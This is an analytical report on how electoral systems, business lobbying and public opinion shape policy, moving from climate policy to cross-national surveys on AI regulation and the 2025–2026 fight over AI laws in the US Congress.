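*Concertation*, in which a few national associations of employers and unions regularly take part in shaping policy before a bill reaches parliament, helps governments reduce industry opposition to climate policy. The government can offer heavy energy users exemptions or refunds in return for not campaigning against the policy. Scandinavian governments did this with carbon taxes in the early 1990s. Finnegan expects that without such bargaining, firms will fight climate laws in public and their political allies will repeal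 the laws after winning power.

Finnegan tested the theory on 18 rich democracies between 1995 and 2009. The measure of strictness is the term λ in the equation

Z = p + λ

where p is the undistorted world price of carbon-based energy, Z is the price its users effectively face, and λ is the difference that taxes, subsidies and regulation make. On average, λ was 655 US dollars per tonne of oil equivalent in Denmark and 13 in France. It was negative in Australia, Canada and the United States, where government policy made such energy cheaper.

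Finnegan measured voting systems using Lijphart's figures for disproportionality, the gap between parties' shares of votes and seats. On the usual index, the four-party example scores 17.3 under plurality voting and 0 under proportional representation. Countries with lower scores had stricter climate policy, even after adjustment for EU membership, veto points, how green the governing parties were, fossil fuel production and economic growth. Consumers in the more proportional countries paid more than industry did. At scores above 10, the difference between consumers and industry was not statistically detectable.

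The evidence on concertation is stronger because concertation changed over time in nine of the countries. When it increased, climate policy became stricter, but only by about a third as much as the differences between countries would suggest. The cost to consumers also rose, while the effect on producers was too small to distinguish from zero. Concertation seemed to matter most under proportional rules. Its estimated effect shrank as disproportionality rose and reached zero at a score of about 11, but this pattern was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

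The evidence that the voting rule itself matters comes from 18 country averages. Proportional representation and concertation usually occur together, so those averages can't separate their effects well. The measure also counts fuel taxes that governments levy mainly to raise revenue, and it misses voluntary agreements with industry. Matto Mildenberger, another political scientist, argues that concertation gives polluting industries a permanent say and locks in weak policy. Finnegan replies that Mildenberger looks only at the costs to producers, and that exempting producers at first lets governments charge consumers more and tighten the rules on industry later.

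It is hard to tell from these results whether policy matched public preferences, because Finnegan found no valid measure of public opinion covering all these countries and years. In the theory, governments elected under proportional representation do better on climate because they can worry less about what voters want in the short term. If people want climate action but object to paying for it, a government that imposes the cost might be serving their considered wishes or overriding them.

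Business opposition to climate policy also varies within a country. Finnegan and Meckling (2026) found in *Fighting the Future* that American firms under the most pressure from short-term investors opposed it more than similar firms with long-term owners.

### Who gets their way in the United States

Gilens and Page measured the influence of the public and organised interests directly, though only in one country. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in federal policy, and checked whether the change happened within four years. They estimated support among people on middle incomes and among people at the 90th percentile of income, who earned about $146,000 per household in 2012 dollars. They also scored the balance of major interest groups on each proposal as

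ln(groups in favour + 1) − ln(groups against + 1)

with lukewarm groups counting as half. The logarithm makes the eleventh group on a side matter less than the second.

Each of the three predicted policy well on its own. When Gilens and Page put them in one model, the effect of average citizens almost vanished. The table gives the model's estimated chance that a proposal became policy when one group's support changed and the others stayed neutral.

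| Whose view changed | Low support | High support |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | about 30% | about 30% |
| Affluent citizens | 18% | 45% |
| Interest groups | 16% | 47% |

Business groups together had nearly twice the influence of mass-membership groups, mostly because about twice as many business groups took a side on a typical issue. An average business group was no more influential than an average membership group. Olson's theory would suggest this, because it holds that the public's disadvantage lies in forming groups in the first place.

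Critics questioned whether the model could separate the influence of middle-income people from that of the affluent, because the two groups' preferences had a correlation of 0.78. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that it tended to underestimate the influence of middle-income people. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, instead counted how often each group got the outcome it wanted. The two groups were on the same side of about 90 per cent of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 per cent of the time.

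Gilens responded that people who get what they want only when richer people agree with them have no real power. The original article called this "democracy by coincidence" and noted that the disagreements include trade, tax and corporate regulation. Counting wins also means treating a two-point difference in support as a disagreement if it straddles 50 per cent, so it is a weak test of who prevails when the groups want very different things.

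Gilens and Page found, independently of their model, that when at least 80 per cent of the public favoured a change, it happened only about 43 per cent of the time. They attribute this partly to the many veto points in American government. They studied only the United States, so they cannot show how much plurality voting contributes.

Lobbying may not explain every mismatch either. In a separate study, Matsusaka (2025) found that American legislators mostly vote according to their own ideology, whatever their constituents think of the bill. Elections usually select people who broadly agree with their district, so mismatches arise on particular issues. On a new issue such as AI, a legislator's general attitude to regulation could matter more than local opinion or lobbying.

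### What this implies for AI safety

The largest AI companies can each afford a political campaign alone, and some already finance American election campaigns and have lobbied over the EU's AI Act. Many details of AI policy are technical, such as which models a law should cover and what tests they must pass. On Culpepper's account, an alarming accident could lead to a law under any voting system, but companies would regain their advantage when public attention faded and officials began writing the standards. Companies would have less influence over a government with its own AI specialists.

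Rogowski and Kayser's theory implies that majoritarian governments should side with the public against AI companies if voters respond to unsafe AI as they do to high prices. But people also use AI products, often for free, and if a safety rule delayed a product they wanted, the same electoral pressure would work against the rule. Under the theory, majoritarian politicians also have no special reason to resist AI companies' money when it goes straight into election advertising.

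In Finnegan's theory, countries with proportional elections and strong concertation have an advantage in climate policy. Part of that advantage may not carry over to AI policy, because safety testing costs companies money but barely affects household bills, so governments have less need for protection from angry voters. Concertation may also be weaker, because Danish ministers could bargain over carbon taxes with Danish industry, but the leading AI developers are mostly American and Chinese and have little stake in Danish employers' associations.

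Rickard's work on geography also suggests that proportional rules would give more weight to public worries about AI, but only if worried people vote on the issue. They live everywhere, while the companies' staff cluster in a few cities.

Gilens and Page's results suggest that broad public support will do little by itself to shape AI policy in the United States, and that the views of affluent Americans and the balance among organised groups should matter more. A bill that splits AI companies evenly has a better chance than one they all oppose, because opposing positions cancel out in the interest-group score.

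Consumer prices and carbon emissions are imperfect comparisons for AI safety because they are easier to observe. Shoppers see prices every week and governments can count tonnes of carbon, but a dangerous flaw in an AI system may stay hidden until it causes harm. Climate policy has also developed slowly. Governments signed the UN climate convention in 1992, but in Finnegan's data the countries with proportional elections and concertation began to tighten their policies markedly only around 2003. If AI rules took that long to tighten, they would come too late for the systems now in use.

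## What people in seven countries want from AI rules, and how far policy departs from it

Finnegan could not check climate policy against public preferences because no survey covered all the countries and years in the study. A comparable survey now exists for AI. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Their results allow a rough estimate of the *polling-to-policy gap*, the difference between the public preferences measured in surveys and the rules in force.

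### Choosing between invented rules

The political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg asked people how far they agreed that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was 5.28, and country averages ranged from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China. To find out what people want regulation to do, Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a *conjoint experiment*, in which people choose between invented options that differ in several features at once. Researchers then work out from many choices how much each feature affects people's decisions.

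Each person saw nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. A computer filled in the features at random. One pair might look like this:

| Feature | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Strengthen people's safety against AI harms | Strengthen technological innovation in AI |
| Who develops the rules | Government authorities | Technology firms |
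| Level | National | International |

Someone who picks Proposal 1 may care about safety or may distrust technology firms, and we can't tell which from one choice. But across 128,151 pairs, safety appeared equally often with governments and with firms, and equally often with national and international rules. So if safety proposals win more often than innovation proposals, the difference in purpose must be the reason.

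Safety proposals won about 56 per cent of the time and innovation proposals about 44 per cent, a gap of 12 percentage points. This gap understates the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43 per cent of pairs. If those pairs split evenly, safety won about 61 per cent of the pairs in which the purposes differed. The gaps for government over firms and for international over national rules were only about 3 points each.

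The next table gives the gaps by country, in percentage points. A minus sign means people leaned towards firms or national rules. Brackets mark gaps that are not statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5 per cent level.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
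| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | (0.4) |
| South Africa | 14.2 | (−3.0) | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | (3.0) | (1.6) | 5.4 |
| China | (1.3) | 10.5 | −4.0 |

In their main text, Lundgren and Tallberg name only China as a country where the safety preference was not significant, but they acknowledge in their supplement that India's also fell just short of significance. The Indian figures are imprecise because few people with little schooling joined the online panel, and the survey company compensated by counting some Indian respondents up to 17 times as heavily as the average. Without these weights, the safety preference is significant in both countries.

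Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in Brazil and South Africa are more open to rules written by firms because their states are less equipped to govern complex technology. They also suggest that the public in China and the United States has less reason to want international rules because both countries lead in AI. These explanations are plausible, but Lundgren and Tallberg proposed them after seeing the results, and each is based on only two countries.

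The experiment used "safety" broadly. The introductions to the three topics mentioned job losses, biased policing and weapons that operate with little human oversight, but not an AI system escaping its developers' control or helping someone make a biological weapon. The 12-point preference is therefore not direct evidence that people want laws on the last two dangers.

People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable preferred safety more strongly, but left-right ideology made little difference. So a government close to its median voter on the left-right scale could still be far from public opinion on AI.

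Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 elite respondents, who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 people who had none of the three. The elite group's preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker, and its preference for government over firms was 8.6 points stronger. If policy follows affluent citizens more closely than average ones, as Gilens and Page found in the United States, it will probably give innovation more weight than most people want.

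Part of this difference may come from the mix of countries. About 48 per cent of the Indian sample and 35 per cent of the Chinese sample counted as high-income, compared with about 13 per cent in Germany, Britain and the United States. People in India and China cared least about safety, and people in China most favoured government rules, so a pooled elite group with many of them would care less about safety and favour government rules more than everyone else. Lundgren and Tallberg did not plan this comparison in advance and describe it as exploratory.

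### Comparing the answers with policy

The three features can combine in eight ways, and Lundgren and Tallberg estimated how often each combination would win. International safety rules developed by governments came first, at about 59 per cent, and national innovation rules developed by firms came last, at about 41 per cent. The researchers liken the first to the EU's AI Act and the last to the American approach, which relies heavily on self-regulation. Among American respondents alone, the estimates were about 60 and 40 per cent, so Americans also preferred something closer to the European model. China's policy matches its public's preferences better, since Chinese respondents favoured government authority and national rules.

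Lundgren and Tallberg matched real policies to designs by judgment, without measuring the policies. The only national and regional powers they considered were the EU, the United States and China. They combined German and British respondents to represent European opinion, although the AI Act does not apply in Britain.

A simple score can extend the comparison to six countries. It excludes China, which has no competitive national elections. It includes India because India fills its parliament through contested elections, although it is an electoral autocracy in the classification that Lundgren and Tallberg used. Each country gets a point for every clear public preference that its national policy met in December 2025, when the survey took place. International rules count only if they are binding. Preferences that could not be distinguished from zero in the survey do not count for or against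 a country.

| Country | Safety or innovation | Government or firms | National or international | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Wants safety. Met: the AI Act restricts risky uses | Wants government. Met: public authorities enforce the Act | Wants international. Met: the Act covers 27 countries | 3 of 3 |
| United Kingdom | Wants safety. Not met: official policy is "pro-innovation", with no general AI law | Wants government. Half met: regulators apply existing law to AI, but companies submit advanced models for testing voluntarily | Wants international. Not met: the rules in force are national | ½ of 3 |
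| United States | Wants safety. Not met: federal policy puts innovation first | Wants government. Not met: federal policy relies largely on self-regulation | No clear preference | 0 of 2 |
| Brazil | Wants safety. Not met: the Senate had passed an AI bill, but the lower house had not | Wants firms. Met by default: without an AI law, companies set most of their own rules | Wants international. Not met: no binding agreement | 1 of 3 |
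| South Africa | Wants safety. Not met: no AI law | No clear preference | Wants international. Not met: no binding agreement | 0 of 2 |
| India | No clear preference | No clear preference | Wants international. Not met: its AI guidelines are national and voluntary | 0 of 1 |

Several of these judgements are debatable. Germany gets full marks even though most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems had not yet taken effect. Britain would score zero if voluntary testing decided the middle column. Brazil earns its point because it has no AI law, but people who want firms to develop regulation may not want to go without it. If Brazil's lower house passed the bill, the country would gain a point for safety and lose one for leaving the rules to firms, so its score would stay the same.

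Germany, Brazil and South Africa elect their lower houses by proportional rules, Germany through a compensatory mixed system. Britain, India and the United States use plurality voting, except in a few American states. On average, policy met 44 per cent of public preferences in the proportional countries and about 6 per cent in the plurality countries.

Nearly all of this apparently large advantage for proportional representation comes from Germany. Without Germany, the proportional average falls to 17 per cent, and the remaining gap depends on the point Brazil gets for having no law. Germany's three points come from the AI Act, which also applies in France, so France would score the same under its majoritarian system if its public shared German preferences.

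Chance could also easily produce this pattern. If the voting rule had no effect and one of the six countries happened to stand out, it would be in the proportional group half the time. Even the clearest possible result, with all three proportional countries scoring higher than all three plurality countries, would happen by chance one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to divide six countries into two groups of three. Brazil and the United States also have powerful presidents, and the countries differ greatly in wealth. Lundgren and Tallberg chose their countries to vary by region, type of regime, economic development and position in AI, and did not test electoral systems.

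### Why other surveys seem to disagree

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data on AI, includes surveys that cover more countries. One of them appears to contradict the experiment. Ipsos (2026), a polling company, conducted it for Google in 21 countries in September and October 2025, only two months before Lundgren and Tallberg's survey. It found that 58 per cent of people thought it more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI innovation, while 41 per cent preferred to protect affected industries through regulation.

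The difference probably comes from the choices the questions offered. Ipsos set medical progress against the protection of industries, while Lundgren and Tallberg set innovation against people's safety. Germans had one of the strongest preferences for safety in the experiment, but 63 per cent of them chose innovation in the Ipsos survey. Indians had the weakest safety preference of the six countries in the experiment, but only 46 per cent of them chose innovation in the Ipsos survey.

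The *AI Index* also includes a 2025 Ipsos survey of 30 countries, in which 54 per cent of people trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The figure was 81 per cent in Singapore, 65 in India, 49 in Germany, 39 in Britain and 31 in the United States, the lowest in the survey. When Pew Research Center (2025) asked about regulating AI "effectively", 44 per cent of Americans trusted their government and 47 per cent did not. Pew also found that, across 25 countries, a median of 53 per cent trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China.

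People can want government rules without trusting the government to make good ones. British and American respondents preferred governments to firms in the experiment, although they were among the least trusting in the Ipsos survey. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) found the same combination in their review of earlier polls, *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*. In 2023, 82 per cent of American voters agreed that technology executives could not be trusted to regulate their own industry, while 68 per cent of British adults had little or no confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI effectively. A law that leaves everything to a distrusted ministry may therefore disappoint people who say they want government regulation.

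### How much the wording matters

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows how much answers can change within a single survey. The institute, an American advocacy group that favours AI safety rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, asking them to choose between two approaches at a time. One approach, "guardrails", meant mandatory safety and security measures for the most advanced models. Another, the "ban", would stop companies from building more powerful systems until research had shown them to be safe.

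| Choice offered | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 14% |
| Guardrails or a ban | 66% to 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 20% |

Support for a ban was 63 per cent when the alternative was no regulation and 21 per cent when it was guardrails. Together, the three results rank guardrails first, a ban second and no regulation last. Support for banning local data centres similarly fell from 57 to 38 per cent when the alternative changed from unregulated data centres to ones with guardrails.

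Forced choices also help with *agreement bias*, some people's tendency to agree with any statement they hear. The institute's largest majorities came from three statements that invited agreement. For example, 86 per cent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", and 6 per cent disagreed. When questions gave arguments for and against a federal safety measure, between 59 and 71 per cent supported the measure. The two kinds of question covered different measures, so the gap in support is not an estimate of the bias. To measure it, the institute could have given half its sample the opposite statement, such as "Companies should not have to build an off switch", and compared the answers.

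Dreksler and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 71 per cent of respondents around the world disagreed that "AI regulation is not needed". Agreement bias would have lowered support for regulation in that survey, so it cannot explain the whole majority in favour.

The bias may be a bigger problem for comparing countries, if people in some places are readier to say yes than in others. In the survey for Google, Ipsos (2026) asked how likely various outcomes were by 2050. In India, 71 per cent said AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, and 81 per cent said the same of AI creating abundance that people could live off, so at least 52 per cent called both likely. In Germany, the figures were 27 and 42 per cent, so it is possible that nobody called both likely. Some people may sincerely think that both futures are possible, but a habit of answering "likely" would produce the same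 numbers. Lundgren and Tallberg noticed something similar in China, where respondents rated every proposal more highly than people elsewhere did. For this reason, their analysis relied mainly on choices between proposals.

### Opinions that people hold lightly

Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment required people to choose between two proposals, even if they had never thought about the subject. They picked the first proposal 55.8 per cent of the time and the second 44.2 per cent, a gap nearly as large as the one between safety and innovation. This suggests that many respondents chose without much thought, but it does not distort the main result, because safety appeared equally often in both positions. About 39 per cent also failed a question that checked whether they were reading the instructions. Preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed, so careless answers seem to have weakened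 the measured preferences rather than created them.

Many people choose "not sure" when a survey offers that option. In an American survey in the *AI Index*, 41 per cent thought federal AI regulation would not go far enough and 27 per cent thought it would go too far, but about a third were not sure. By contrast, 65 per cent told the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) that the government had done "too little". The two questions differ in more than one way, since the first is about future rules and the second is about the record so far.

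The share of Americans counted as excited about AI also depends largely on where the pollster puts people with mixed feelings. When Pew Research Center (2026) offered "equally concerned and excited" as an answer, 37 per cent of Americans chose it, 52 per cent were more concerned and 9 per cent more excited. Ipsos offered no middle answer, and 33 per cent of Americans chose the excited side, though most of them said they were also somewhat concerned. *The Ipsos AI Monitor 2026* (Social Science Research Council, 2026), a summary of a newer survey of 32 countries, reports that mixed feelings are increasingly common.

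Even voters with alarming beliefs about AI may give the issue little weight at an election. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27 per cent of American voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues.

### Costs that the questions leave out

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of every question. The question that produced the 78 per cent result mentioned preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control in its description of guardrails, but no cost. Its description of no regulation stressed that the makers of AI models would face no additional rules. The institute's report says that its central questions included the counterargument to regulation, but this one did not. Other questions did mention slower innovation and more red tape.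 When people read such objections to national security testing, 59 per cent supported the testing and 23 per cent opposed it.

Even those questions did not say how large the drawbacks would be. Suppose that 70 per cent of people support compulsory testing if it delays new products by a month, 55 per cent if it delays them by six months and 40 per cent if it delays them by two years. People could honestly answer a question about "safety testing" with any of these delays in mind, but most would not support a law that caused a two-year delay. Lundgren and Tallberg's proposals had the same limitation, because the only stated drawback of choosing safety was losing a proposal aimed at innovation.

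Republicans were less supportive of international cooperation when pollsters stated a rival goal more directly. The institute asked whether the United States should work with other countries on shared safety standards, and gave arguments on both sides. Republicans supported the idea by 49 to 33 per cent. A month earlier, Fox News (2026) had asked voters to choose between coordinating with other countries and acting independently, and about six in ten Republicans chose acting independently. Lundgren and Tallberg found no clear preference either way among Americans.

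The institute also recruited its respondents from online panels of volunteers. It reports a margin of error of 4.2 points, but Ipsos states that conventional margins of error do not apply to such polls. The institute points out that YouGov, a larger pollster, got similar answers when it repeated some of the questions in 2023, but YouGov also relies on volunteers.

### From "regulation" to a particular law

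A legislature that knew exactly how many people support regulation would still have to choose among many policies. In Verasight's June survey, *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), American adults could select any policies they wanted from a list. Only 8.7 per cent chose doing nothing, but the most popular policy, a tax that would fund payments to the public, got 39.9 per cent. Lists like this usually produce lower figures than separate yes-or-no questions, so some policies may still have majority support. The results show that nearly everyone can want action while disagreeing about what to do first.

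The institute's forced-choice questions suggest that many people would accept a law that was not their first choice. Most of those who would choose a ban over no rules must also prefer guardrails to no rules, since only 8 per cent of all respondents chose no regulation over guardrails. This flexibility also makes it harder to tell whether a country's policy matches public opinion. A law that only required companies to publish safety plans and one that required a licence for every advanced model would both count as "regulation", so supporters of either could cite the same poll.

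The institute also asked about a bill requiring companies to test their most powerful models before release. After reading arguments on both sides, 71 per cent of respondents supported it and 13 per cent opposed it. No American federal statute requires such tests, so policy departs from public opinion on this point. The size of the gap is uncertain, but support for federal oversight varied by only 19 points across the institute's eight versions of that question, far less than the 58-point lead here. A large enough delay or price rise might still reverse the result.

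To compare countries, researchers need to ask the same narrow question in each one and check the answers against its law, as Rasmussen and colleagues did for 20 other policies. Lundgren and Tallberg come closest to this for AI, but they asked people about the purpose of the rules, and a government can claim to share the public's purpose while adopting almost any law.

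## The United States Congress: wide support for regulation, few votes decided by it

American pollsters have asked about federal AI policy often enough since 2025 to show whether opinion has moved. Over the same period, Congress argued about AI many times but passed almost no laws on it. In November 2026, voters gave Democrats control of both chambers.

### What Americans told pollsters

Most Americans supported AI regulation before the campaign began. In August 2025, 68 per cent told Reuters and Ipsos that government should regulate AI to protect public safety, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). Six months later, 65 per cent of adults, including 77 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans, said government had done "too little", according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*. Even among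 people who expected AI's effect on the country to be "very positive", 43 per cent agreed.

The center repeated the question in June and July, mostly with the same people. The share answering "too little" was 68 per cent overall and 58 per cent among Republicans, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 2 June, two weeks before this second round began, the Trump administration issued an executive order that modestly increased oversight of the most advanced models, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It*. The overall rise could be chance, but under the thermostat model the order might have been expected to lower the figure. Either few people noticed the order or few thought it was enough.

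Other pollsters got similar results with different questions. In a Fox News poll in May, 77 per cent of registered voters said federal action on AI regulation was extremely or very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in early October, 57 per cent said the Trump administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough, and 54 per cent said the same of Congress. Stricter rules had the support of 80 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans. The October figures come from a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026).

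Some of the margins probably depend heavily on wording. Fox News also asked whether regulation should prioritize protecting the public interest or promoting innovation, and respondents chose the public interest by 80 to 19 per cent. Few people would oppose the public interest in a poll. For *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026), the progressive polling group Navigator Research asked 3,000 midterm voters after the election to choose between a progressive and a conservative statement on each of 17 issues. More regulation of AI won by 48 points. Still, questions with quite different wording all produced majorities in the same direction, and those majorities included Republicans.

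Opinion is much less settled on who should write the rules. When Annenberg asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 52 per cent chose the federal government, 15 per cent chose the states and 33 per cent were not sure. When Fox News offered more choices in December 2025, 28 per cent of voters chose the technology industry, 26 per cent state governments and 24 per cent Congress. This uncertainty matters because Congress has spent much of its time on AI arguing about the states' role.

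### What Congress did

*Pre-emption* means a national law overriding state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races* (Curi, 2026) describes the bipartisan backlash that followed. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban, and the ban's chief sponsor, the Republican Ted Cruz, voted to remove it. The ban would not have replaced state rules with federal ones, so the 52 per cent who want Washington to take the lead did not necessarily support it.

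Republican leaders tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill and failed. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the states' rules stay in force unless a court or Congress overturns them.

The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, also includes pre-emption, but combines it with federal rules for advanced models. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects the next Congress to pass a stronger law, with tougher safety standards, compulsory testing and approval of the most powerful models, and narrower pre-emption.

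| Measure | What it would do or does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the 2025 budget bill | Ban state AI regulation for ten years | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Pre-emption in the 2025 defence bill | Override state AI laws | Congress left it out |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Directs lawsuits against state AI laws | In effect, but state laws stand until a court rules |
| Executive order, June 2026 | Modestly increases oversight of advanced models | In effect |
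| Voluntary principles, autumn 2026 | Large developers agree to steps such as independent audits | No stated penalty for breaking them |
| Ratepayer Protection Act | Stop households paying for grid upgrades that data centres need | Failed |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal rules for advanced models, with pre-emption | Not law at the November election |

Any bill that has not become law by 3 January 2027, when the new Congress meets, lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. In 2025 Congress did pass the narrow Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

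In Matsusaka's terms, federal policy has been a little responsive to public opinion but not very congruent with it. The June order and the voluntary principles moved policy in the direction most people wanted. But neither is a statute requiring companies to test their models, and the next president could quickly withdraw the order.

### How a majority view can stall

American voters choose between two parties, each with positions on taxes, abortion, immigration, war and many other issues. A voter who wants AI regulated can vote on that basis only if the parties differ on AI and the voter cares more about AI than about the other issues. For most of 2026 the parties did not look very different on AI. In an April Fox News poll, 51 per cent of voters said Democrats would handle AI better and 46 per cent said Republicans, a gap within the margin of error. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris,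 the Democrat whom Trump beat in 2024, would have done better or worse than Trump on eight subjects. The share answering "about the same" was highest for AI regulation, at 24 per cent.

Proportional representation would bundle AI less tightly with other issues, because people who care most about AI could vote for a small party that did too. In the poll Jain reported, 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. If half of them voted for a party devoted to AI safety, it would win about 13 of the 435 House seats under a proportional rule with no threshold. Under plurality voting, 3 per cent spread across the country would win no seats, and the less hostile large party might lose a few as a result. But the 13 members would have leverage only if neither large party had a majority.

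A bill that every House member supports can still fail in the Senate, where the *filibuster* allows 41 of the 100 senators to block most bills by refusing to end debate. A bill therefore normally needs 60 votes. Budget bills are exempt, so the proposed 2025 ban on state rules could have become law with a bare majority. The president can also veto a bill, and overturning a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Neither obstacle depends on how Americans elect the House. The filibuster also protects state AI laws, since a bill to override them would usually need 60 votes too.

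In 2025 and 2026, however, a bill had to get past Republican leaders before it could face a filibuster, because their party controlled both chambers and they decided which bills came to a vote. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that the president opposed slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage. In the same October poll, 67 per cent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. A Republican senator who agreed with that majority had to weigh that view against the risk of a quarrel with the party's leader.

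Safe seats make the quarrel more dangerous for members of Congress. Where one party always wins, the real contest is the *primary*, the earlier vote in which a party picks its candidate. A member in such a district has more to fear from a well-financed challenger in the same party than from the general public. If Republican primary voters resemble the Republicans in Annenberg's survey, most of them also want more AI regulation, so a safe seat does not by itself set a member against the public on AI. But it does mean that a few million dollars spent in a low-turnout primary, on an issue other than AI, can end a member's career.

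### Super PACs spend, then retreat

A *super PAC* is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. AI companies' leaders and investors financed two rival super PAC networks. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Silicon Valley investors. Public First, which says it favours tighter regulation, launched some months later to counter it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that none of the money be spent on elections.

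Their model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a very large fund, punishing candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules and rewarding allies in both parties. Much of the effect should come from races where the group spends nothing, because legislators who have watched a colleague lose may stop opposing the industry to avoid being targeted themselves.

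The two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million (42 per cent) on one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law, was running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District. Leading the Future opposed him and Public First's side supported him. Because both networks spent so heavily, the contest was a poor test of what industry money can achieve. It did make the spending itself news, and Sledge suggests that it forced the industry out of public view.

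By late October, only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election, and the larger network was spending modestly, mostly in safe seats. Observers Sledge interviewed think the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. Culpepper's theory predicts something like this, since organised business loses its advantage when the public starts to pay attention. Another explanation is that a donation to someone certain to win buys goodwill in the next Congress, and a super PAC that spends little in close races has fewer defeats to explain afterwards.

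Leading the Future did enter one competitive race, in South Carolina, where the Republican senator Darline Graham took in $4.5 million of AI money and lost to Annie Andrews, whose advertisements called her "Data Center Darline". Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports these details and estimates that Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres. That is nearly three times what both AI networks spent in the primaries.

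The unorganised side had the bigger budget here, which Olson's theory would not predict. A political party solved the free-rider problem. Residents who dislike data centres did not have to organise nationally, because Democrats expected to win seats with the issue and raised the money themselves. Spending on pre-emption, a less visible issue, was much smaller. The Democratic group Tomorrow Together spent $4 million attacking four House Republicans for their 2025 votes to block state AI rules, though the ban was a small part of the budget they had voted for.

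### How many votes AI decided

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November 2026. The next morning, ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) projected 54 Democratic senators, a gain of seven, and 44 Republicans, with two seats undecided. Its poll of voters showed Democratic House candidates leading by about 54 to 44 per cent. Hashim wrote that day that the party might end up with as many as 261 House seats, or 60 per cent. Plurality voting therefore gave Democrats a bonus of up to six percentage points, though they would also have won a majority, about 235 seats, under a purely proportional rule.

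How much AI had to do with this depends on which poll one reads. The next table puts the questions side by side.

| Poll | What voters had to say | Subject | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cygnal, after the election | Which issue drove their vote | AI | 1% |
| NBC News, October | The most important issue facing the country | AI data centres | 3% |
| TrueDot, late October | The most important issue in their vote | Data centres | 3% |
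| Jain, May–June | Their top two issues | AI | 6% |
| AP Voter Poll, at the election | Whether it was "crucial" to their vote | AI data centres | About 25% |
| TrueDot, half the sample | Whether candidates' positions influenced their vote at all | Data centres | 33% |
| NBC News exit poll | Whether it was a crucial or major factor | AI and data centres | 56% |
| TrueDot, the other half | How much candidates' positions influenced their vote ("a lot" or "some") | Data centres | 57% |

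The Cygnal figure comes from Mills, and the result of NBC's October poll comes from the magazine Reason. The TrueDot, AP and exit-poll figures come from *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026), a review of the year's polling on the subject. OpenAI, which had an interest in a low number, paid for the TrueDot survey, but NBC got the same 3 per cent with a similar question.

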